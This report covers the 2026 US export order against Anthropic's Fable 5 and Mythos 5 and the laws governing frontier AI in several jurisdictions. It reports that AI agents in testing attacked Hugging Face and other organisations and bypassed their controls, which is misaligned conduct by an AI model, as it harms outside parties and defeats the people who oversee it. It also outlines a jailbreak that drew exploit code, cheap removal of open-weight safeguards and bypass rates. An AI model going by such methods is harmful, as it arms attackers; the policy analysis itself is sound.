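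Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak consisted mainly of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard, applied across the industry, would stop almost every new release.

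In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) summarises the government's side, as given by David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar. Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that the export control was a last resort. He described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon".

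Anthropic published a fuller account when the controls ended. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's first statement omitted the exploit code, which made Amazon's findings sound milder than they were. But when Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and every model tested could reproduce the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

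These were the company's own tests, but Amazon took part in the review, and the government has published nothing that contradicts them. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, as S&P Global (2026) reported. Asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre. Weak safeguards had supposedly justified the order, but according to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the original safeguards and the repaired ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

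The restrictions ended in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first, because the government was willing to trust its users. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that the sudden loss of access had also unsettled allied countries. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a filter that blocked Amazon's technique.

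Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to later models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before release. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share its reports on attackers before publishing them, and set aside computing power for government research. In his withdrawal letter, Lutnick summarised the company's commitments more loosely as detecting and fixing security risks, working with the government on standards for releases, and reporting malicious activity.

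### Judging how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic and the government had looked at the same report and disagreed about how much it mattered. No common standard existed for settling the disagreement, so Anthropic and its partners, including Amazon, began drafting their severity scale. The last column of the table applies the scale's four criteria to Amazon's technique as Anthropic described it. These ratings are illustrative, not official scores.

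| Criterion | Low score | High score | Amazon's technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models and common tools can do the same | The jailbreak speeds up even experts significantly | Low: weaker models matched the results |
| Breadth | Works for one narrow task | Works for many kinds of attack | Probably low, but disputed |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try | Possibly high: the request was simple |
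| Discoverability | Needs specialist knowledge | Widely known and available online | Uncertain: simple, but not public at first |

A jailbreak can be easy to use and still give an attacker almost nothing. Amazon's technique would presumably score close to zero, just as a jailbreak that reveals Log4Shell would today.

The criteria are sensible, though Anthropic has an obvious interest in a scale that gives a low score to the report that led to its models being shut down. Outsiders can check the first criterion by giving the same task to other models, but breadth is harder to measure. Officials may have worried less about the flaws in Amazon's report than about what else the same technique could extract, and testers can find that out only by trying it on harder targets. Anthropic says the technique reached only into its filters' safety margin.

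For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promises to start deploying protections as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It also announced a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and a programme for outside researchers to submit new jailbreaks. The severity scale does not bind the government, and it does not set a score that would justify taking a model off the market.

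### The legal basis

The order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment period that usually precedes a new regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Applying one to every foreign national was unprecedented.

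Lutnick required a licence for foreign use rather than banning it. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* describes the online system through which Anthropic could apply, and notes that ignoring the letter could bring criminal and civil penalties. The requirement amounted to a shutdown for a public chatbot, though it would suit a chipmaker with a few known buyers.

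Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries. Freifeld reported for Reuters that Lutnick warned of this risk in his letter and named China and Russia.

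Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give that concern some factual basis. But a danger from Chinese and Russian intelligence services does not explain a licence requirement for Canadians, and the firm found no precedent for using the regulation worldwide. Four House members from both parties questioned the other ground in a letter of 18 June, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires before it identifies an emerging technology. Kessler later said that "is informed" letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. That does not explain how BIS met the requirement the lawmakers had asked about.

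The order covered people inside the United States through the deemed export rule. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in California, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. The rule makes sense for technical knowledge because an engineer can carry it home without shipping anything.

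But it applies only if the company releases the technology. An Anthropic engineer who works with the model weights probably receives it. A subscriber who types questions and reads answers never sees the weights, the model's design or its source code. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without a transfer of technology or source code, was not an export, and those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology alone is not a release. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. The bill would have little purpose if BIS already had that power.

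Commerce could respond that users can copy a model's abilities from its answers through distillation, which Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing. Harvard Law Review compares this argument with the treatment of ordinary programs. People can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make a chatbot's answer a controlled release.

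Rozenshtein raises a stronger argument, that some answers may themselves be controlled technology. An answer containing information necessary to develop a restricted hacking tool might qualify, and the company clearly releases its answers to users. But this would justify controlling only the dangerous answers given to foreigners, unless Fable's filters were too weak to separate them from the rest. Lutnick's letter also restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers. The legal case therefore looks reasonable for foreign employees who handle the weights but weak for ordinary users.

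### The lawsuit that ended too soon

A lawsuit by Legion LegalTech, a San Jose start-up that makes software for lawyers to draft court documents, might have settled the question. TechSpot reports that the company employs Canadians who work from Canada. On 23 June, Legion sued the government in federal court in Washington and asked the judge to cancel the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its legal authority. In The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion describes the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

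Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so the case produced no ruling on whether using a model remotely is an export. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, as saying the case was "never just about Legion". She wanted to know whether an agency could switch off commercial AI without warning, evidence or process.

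The order lasted 18 days, and Legion took 11 of them to file its complaint. A short control can do a lot of damage and still end before a judge rules on it. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

Other developers have reason to take this seriously. Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House committee that companies now know the agency has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if they don't follow the path in Executive Order 14409, even though the order calls that path voluntary.

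### Controlling a file, a service or computing power

The United States has tried two other ways of keeping advanced AI from foreign rivals. In January 2025, shortly before the Biden administration ended, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and created a new export category for the weights of certain models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describe the aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying buyers that accepted security conditions. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was abandoning it.

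The category for model weights remained in the regulations, unenforced, until November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) removed it. The same document introduced a rule on chips, because overseas data centres had been renting advanced American chips to Chinese companies that could not import them. The rule requires a licence to supply such chips to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

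Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule counts computing power across linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a customer's work between buildings. The limit is 12 million units on the government's scale of processing performance. Data centres already above it have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence to continue the service. The rule exempts online shops' and social networks' recommendation systems, which BIS does not consider a comparable threat.

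| Control | What it restricts | Whom it targets | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights rule, January 2025 | A file: the weights of certain models | Recipients abroad, with access for those that accept security conditions | Never enforced; removed in November 2026 |
| Letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | A service: any use of Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Every foreign person, including those in the United States | Withdrawn after 18 days; Commerce may reimpose it |
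| Remote chip-access rule, November 2026 | Computing power: advanced chips in data centres | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country | In force since 19 November |

Each control leaves a different gap. A rule on weights could stop a developer from sending its model to a foreign data centre, but it would not affect people who use the model through a website, because the weights never leave the developer's servers. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that access to a capability is what crosses the border. The chip rule makes it harder for a Chinese company to train a powerful model of its own, but does not stop the same company from using an American model to find software flaws. Only a control on the service covers that kind of use, but it also affects by far the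 most harmless users.

The chip rule also has a stronger legal basis than the June letter. Chips are physical goods that BIS has long controlled, so the agency can make a licence depend on what the buyer will do with them, without having to argue that renting out a computer is itself an export. BIS also published the text and invited comments until January 2027, although the rule took effect on the day of publication.

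### Nationality as an access tier

The June order in effect created two access tiers, one for Americans and permanent residents and one for everyone else. These tiers matched the danger poorly, because nationality is a weak predictor of whether someone will misuse a model and the jailbreak worked the same way for anyone. If two Canadian engineers worked at the same American power company, one as a permanent resident and the other on a temporary work visa, only the first could have used Fable to fix the company's software. An American criminal who knew the jailbreak would have kept access.

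Enforcing such a tier would also require far more checking than current verification programmes do. Anthropic would have to establish the legal status of every user, and rely on other companies to do the same for products they build with its models. Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to look for indirect access too, such as an internal tool or automated agent that passes a foreign employee's request to a restricted model. A small start-up might find it cheaper to stop using the model, or to keep foreign staff off work that uses it.

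The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, who needed a licence to use the two models until the exemption of 26 June. By then, most of the company's work on repairing the safeguards was over. Rozenshtein warned that this kind of control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. He thought that if it lasted, American AI companies would find it much harder to secure foreign talent.

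The disruption to customers depended on how easily they could switch models. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so many could use Opus 4.8 instead. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that the 18-day outage was longer than the brief ones for which software contracts usually offer compensation, but shorter than those that let a customer cancel. The firm now advises clients to address government-ordered shutdowns in their contracts and to have a replacement model ready.

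Some customers may switch to a foreign model. William Reinsch, who once oversaw US export controls, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that overly strict controls have repeatedly pushed buyers towards foreign alternatives, in fields from satellites to encryption. He thinks loose controls also fail, because products sold everywhere eventually reach China and Russia. In this case an alternative already existed, because Kimi K2.7 had found the same flaws as Fable. Keeping foreigners away from Fable therefore did little to deny them the ability that had caused the alarm, but it cut them off from everything else the model could do.

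The government soon turned to rules based on organisations, which are more practical than rules based on individuals' nationality. The exemption of 26 June let foreign employees of approved organisations use Mythos 5, and the November chip rule depends on where a company has its headquarters. An organisation has an address, owners and a record that a developer can check, and it can supervise its own staff. Shell companies can hide their owners, so these checks will sometimes fail. But a developer can investigate a few hundred organisations more thoroughly than hundreds of millions of people, so restricting access by country is more realistic for a small programme like the one for Mythos than for a public model like Fable.

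## What laws in Europe, the American states and China require

Most AI statutes regulate how developers manage risk and let developers decide who may use their models. The European Union, California and New York require the developers of the largest models to look for serious dangers and explain what they are doing about them. None of these laws contains anything like Anthropic's three cybersecurity tiers or specifies what a penetration tester has to prove. The export order of June 2026, by contrast, determined who lost access but set no rules for how Anthropic should test or protect its models.

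### Systemic-risk models in the EU

The EU's AI Act has two categories with confusingly similar names. A high-risk system is one used for a sensitive purpose, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Even a simple program that sorts CVs can be high-risk, and its maker then has duties such as ensuring data quality and human oversight. A systemic-risk model is a general-purpose model capable enough to threaten public health, safety or security on a large scale. Claude Mythos almost certainly belongs in this category because of its abilities, regardless of how people use it. If an employer used it to screen applicants, the rules for high-risk systems would also apply.

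According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is a systemic-risk model if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as one. The Act presumes such capabilities if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, but the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, and may argue that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests.

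*Article 55* of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out the extra duties. The developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking its safeguards; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model against theft and tampering. These duties began in August 2025, but developers of models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply.

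The article is short, and the detail is in the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Developers can sign it to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign has the same duties under the Act, but must show the Commission that it meets them in another adequate way.

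The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. For each risk, the company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The company then explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. This is close to what developers' own safety frameworks already did, and the company still defines the tiers itself.

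The Code's tiers classify models, not users, but its examples of possible safeguards include staged access, such as letting only vetted users reach a model through an API. A trusted-access programme can therefore help a developer comply, but the developer may rely on filters or other measures instead. The developer must also specify which attackers its security is meant to keep out, including insiders and outside groups that do not work for a state. It sends a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, but does not need the office's approval before release.

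### What the Commission can enforce

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Commission can demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and request changes. An evaluation can include the source code, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to carry it out.

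Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the Commission may ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The third power matters most for access. The Commission can ask for risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The article does not require this for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, only the general condition that the measure be necessary and appropriate. The Commission can also discuss the problem with the developer first and make any commitments the developer offers legally binding.

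The wording seems broad enough for the Commission to restrict a model to verified users, though it has not yet tried. Such a measure would resemble what the US government did to GPT-5.6 and Fable 5. The main difference is that a developer could see the rules in advance and challenge the decision in the EU's courts. The Commission can also keep a dangerous model off the European market, but it can't order an American company to give European defenders access to one.

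Although the Act uses the word "request", a developer that refuses one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million.

The first test of these powers concerns what AI agents did before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and a Claude model under test at Anthropic attacked three organisations. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) covered the Commission's inquiries in October. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the companies' replies. Reports that the EU is already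 investigating the two companies are therefore premature if "investigating" means formal proceedings.

Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* reproduces, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market, and OpenAI's agents were running on experimental models in an internal evaluation. But Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also treat a model's life cycle as starting with its main training run, well before it goes on sale.

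The second reading fits the Act's purpose better, because a model can do harm over the internet before it has any customers. But the exemption is in the Act's text, and the guidelines do not bind the courts. If the lawyers who doubt the Act's reach are right, the EU can recall a model that the public is using but may have little power over a more dangerous one that a company is still testing.

### California's SB 53

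SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review. It applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

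The text of the law, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to:

- publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year
- publish a report with each new model, summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models, normally every three months
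- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury

Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but the penalty clause covers only large developers. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a danger, and forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

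California requires the framework to explain how the company defines and assesses its thresholds, but sets no thresholds of its own. A large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, so a voluntary promise becomes a legal duty for as long as it stays in the document. To drop a promise, a company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to approve the justification. The law therefore gives companies some reason to promise less. Anthropic keeps a separate document for its legal duties, so breaking a commitment that appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy may not carry the same penalty.

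Two details of SB 53 affect access tiers. A company's report on a new model must state any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on the model's use. The law also says a company "deploys" a model when it makes it available to any third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving a covered model to 50 selected organisations, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing, would normally count as deployment, so a company can't avoid publishing its risk assessments by keeping a model from the general public.

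The definition of catastrophic risk covers a single incident in which a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. For weapons of mass destruction, expert-level help to a human is enough, but for cyberattacks the model has to act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The definition therefore seems to exclude a criminal who uses a model to write an exploit and then directs the attack personally, although much of what Anthropic and OpenAI restrict is exactly this kind of help. The EU's Code does cover such help, because it includes models that make large-scale attacks easier for people.

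The law also excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source, such as a library book, that is not another AI model.

### The lawsuit against OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face may not count as a critical safety incident under SB 53. A loss of control qualifies only if it causes death or injury, or if the resulting harm reaches the catastrophic level, and nobody has reported either. The only other clause that might apply covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, outside a test meant to provoke deception, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents did bypass controls, but it is debatable whether they met the rest of that definition.

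California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under older state laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, misled the public about its safeguards and did not follow its own internal policies. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The state still has to prove these allegations.

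Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so he would have to prove 400 violations to match one maximum fine under SB 53. He is also asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices. This could matter more than the money, because a court order could change how OpenAI tests its next model, while SB 53 itself provides only for fines after a breach.

### New York's RAISE Act

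New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amended law is closer to California's SB 53 and defines large developers by revenue instead of computing power.

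The amendment also removed the provision closest to a limit on access. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended version, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), contains no such ban. It copies California's definitions of a frontier model, a large developer and catastrophic risk almost word for word, including the narrow treatment of cyberattacks.

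New York is stricter in several other ways. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has happened, while California allows 15 days from discovery. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can also add reporting rules without the state having to pass another law.

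A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement only has to give the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. Unlike a licensing body, the office does not judge whether the model is safe. A company that fails to file can be charged $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the annual revenue of the smallest company the rule covers.

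New York was still setting up enforcement of the RAISE Act in the autumn. Its new AI oversight office got its first full-time employee in September, and Governor Hochul said the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch", according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). In November, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (Chip Dispatch, 2026) reported that developers could now register, and listed an Illinois law, SB 315, as also starting in 2027. A week later, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026).

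The federal government may try to stop these laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order of 11 December 2025 in which President Trump told agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to win in court or Congress would have to act. Both states' laws already let officials accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's own, if it is at least roughly as strict.

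### Why these laws count computing operations

The number of training operations is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more.

A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The EU would presume it to be a systemic-risk model, but it would not be a frontier model in California or New York. The table shows the results for some other cases, all hypothetical except Evo 2, the Arc Institute's DNA model.

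| Model | Training operations | Above the EU's 10²⁵? | Above the states' 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| The same, followed by 7 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning | 1.06 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| The same size and data, but using only a tenth of its parameters for each token | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Evo 2: 40 billion parameters, 9 trillion letters of DNA | about 2.2 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

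The second row matters because the state laws count training done after the first run, and developers now do a great deal of it. A model can therefore pass the threshold months after that run. The third row describes a common design that sends each token through a small part of the network. Such a model may store nearly as much knowledge as the one in the first row, yet its developer would avoid the EU's presumption.

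Training computation is a poor measure of a specific danger, as Evo 2 shows. Its developers removed viruses that infect humans from its training data because they worried about misuse, but training it took only about a fifth of the operations needed to trigger the EU's presumption. A chatbot trained mostly on novels could use fifty times as many and be useless to a virologist. Safeguards don't change the number either, so Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 get the same result.

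Computation thresholds also become less effective over time. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for the same ability to a third each year, the rate Anthropic used in an example. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, so the New York and California laws would no longer cover it. After three years it would take 3.7 × 10²⁴ and fall below the EU's threshold as well. The model would be just as dangerous, unless defences had improved.

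Legislators use computation anyway because the alternatives are harder to apply. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. Under the law's criteria for these definitions, developers should be able to tell before training whether they will be covered, the answer should be simple to work out, and outsiders should be able to check it. Tests of dangerous abilities meet none of these criteria. They can be run only once the model exists, their scores depend on how hard the testers try, and the threshold for the US government's cyber benchmark is classified.

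Computation does well on the first two points but less well on the third, since companies seldom publish how many parameters or tokens they used and outsiders have to estimate. Using computation also spares small companies without a separate rule, because they cannot afford that much training.

A computation threshold is a defensible way to decide who has to test their models, but these laws mostly leave developers to decide whether a particular model is dangerous. The EU has the better design here because the Commission can add a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, whereas California and New York would have to change their laws.

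### China's rules for public services

China's main rules depend on who receives a service, not on how much computation was used to train the model. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use a model without offering it to the public. A developer that gave a powerful hacking model only to a few security companies might therefore be exempt. In California, the same release would count as deployment if the model were covered by the state's law.

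In China, the provider of a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. This gives officials more control before release than the Western laws do, but much of what they check is political. The Measures require content to uphold "core socialist values" and ban material that incites people to subvert the state. They also prohibit discrimination and infringing others' rights.

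A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024 sets numerical thresholds for part of the assessment. The provider needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. Neither the EU nor the two American states limit wrongful refusals in this way. Such a limit could have helped the biologists and security researchers whom Fable's filters blocked, but only if the questions resembled their work.

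Chinese rules also come closer to regulating individual users. The Measures require a provider that finds someone using its service for illegal activity to warn the user, limit what they can do, or suspend or end their access, and to report them to the authorities. Separate rules on synthetic media, in force since 2023, require providers to verify users' real identities, for example through a phone number. These checks let the state trace who produced something, but they do not give verified scientists or security testers more capable answers, as a trusted-access programme would.

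Chinese officials' thinking about dangerous capabilities has moved closer to that of Western developers. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which Chinese standards bodies published in September 2025, discusses the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and the loss of human control. The framework, which is guidance rather than law, suggests grading risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread.

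### The laws side by side

The table covers the rules for general-purpose models, not those for high-risk systems.

| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Power to restrict access | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | The Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
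| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a framework, publish model reports, report incidents within 15 days | None in the act | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The same as California | Similar to California, plus a disclosure statement; report incidents within 72 hours | No operation in the state without a filed statement, but no review of the model's safety | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for failing to file |
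| China, Interim Measures | Offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | Control content; for services that could influence opinion, pass a security assessment and register the algorithm | Officials can order a service suspended; providers must act against users who break the law | Mostly set by other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and data |

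## Open weights, theft and copying

Every access tier depends on the developer keeping control of the model weights. Anthropic can ask a penetration tester for a passport because the tester has to send each request to Anthropic's servers. If the tester could run Mythos on their own computer, they would have no reason to apply for access. Developers can lose this control if they publish the weights or someone steals them. A competitor can also train an imitation on a hosted model's answers.

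### What a developer gives up

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor its use, update existing copies or withdraw access. If someone finds a jailbreak in a hosted model, the developer can retrain a classifier and protect every user at once. With an open-weight model, it can only publish a safer version and hope that people switch. The European Commission could order the developer to withdraw the model from the EU market, but existing copies would still work.

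Safety tests also become less informative. Toh and Jain observe that an evaluation covers one model, but people who download that model can retrain it, merge it with others or connect it to new tools, then publish the result. A government that tested the original may know little about the version an attacker uses.

### How cheaply people can remove safeguards

In 2023, researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 in computing, in one of several experiments that Toh and Jain cite. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, is far more dangerous. In *Open weights, no brakes*, a commentary on Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, Vonk (2026) puts the cost of removing its safeguards at about $1,200.

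Many attackers would not need to spend even that. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but government testers got a similar result with another Chinese model. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, refused none of the institute's cyber tasks, although AISI had not modified or jailbroken it.

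People can undo a model's training to refuse, so some developers, including Evo 2's, leave dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of a language model's training data. The model resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, many more than models protected by earlier methods had, but it could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

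Moonshot tried something similar for cybersecurity, cutting hacking data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). AISI still found the model about as good at simulated attacks as Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. The model might have been better at them without the cut, so the method may still have had some effect. But writing exploits relies heavily on general programming skill, and developers don't want to remove that from models they sell to programmers. Specialised knowledge of pathogens is probably easier to leave out.

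### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the lag as the time between an open model's release and the release of the first closed model that scored at least as well. For example, yaroslavvb (2026) calculates in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that Z.ai's earlier model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months, with a score of 51 on a general index. Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60 by then. The lag shows how long an ability took to become openly available, but not how long open developers will need to match today's best closed model.

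Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier differ because they are based on different tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* bases its estimates on an index of general ability. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, assessed GLM-5.2 overall and in cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 short tasks and simulated networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of cyber ability.

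| Estimate | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | 4 months |
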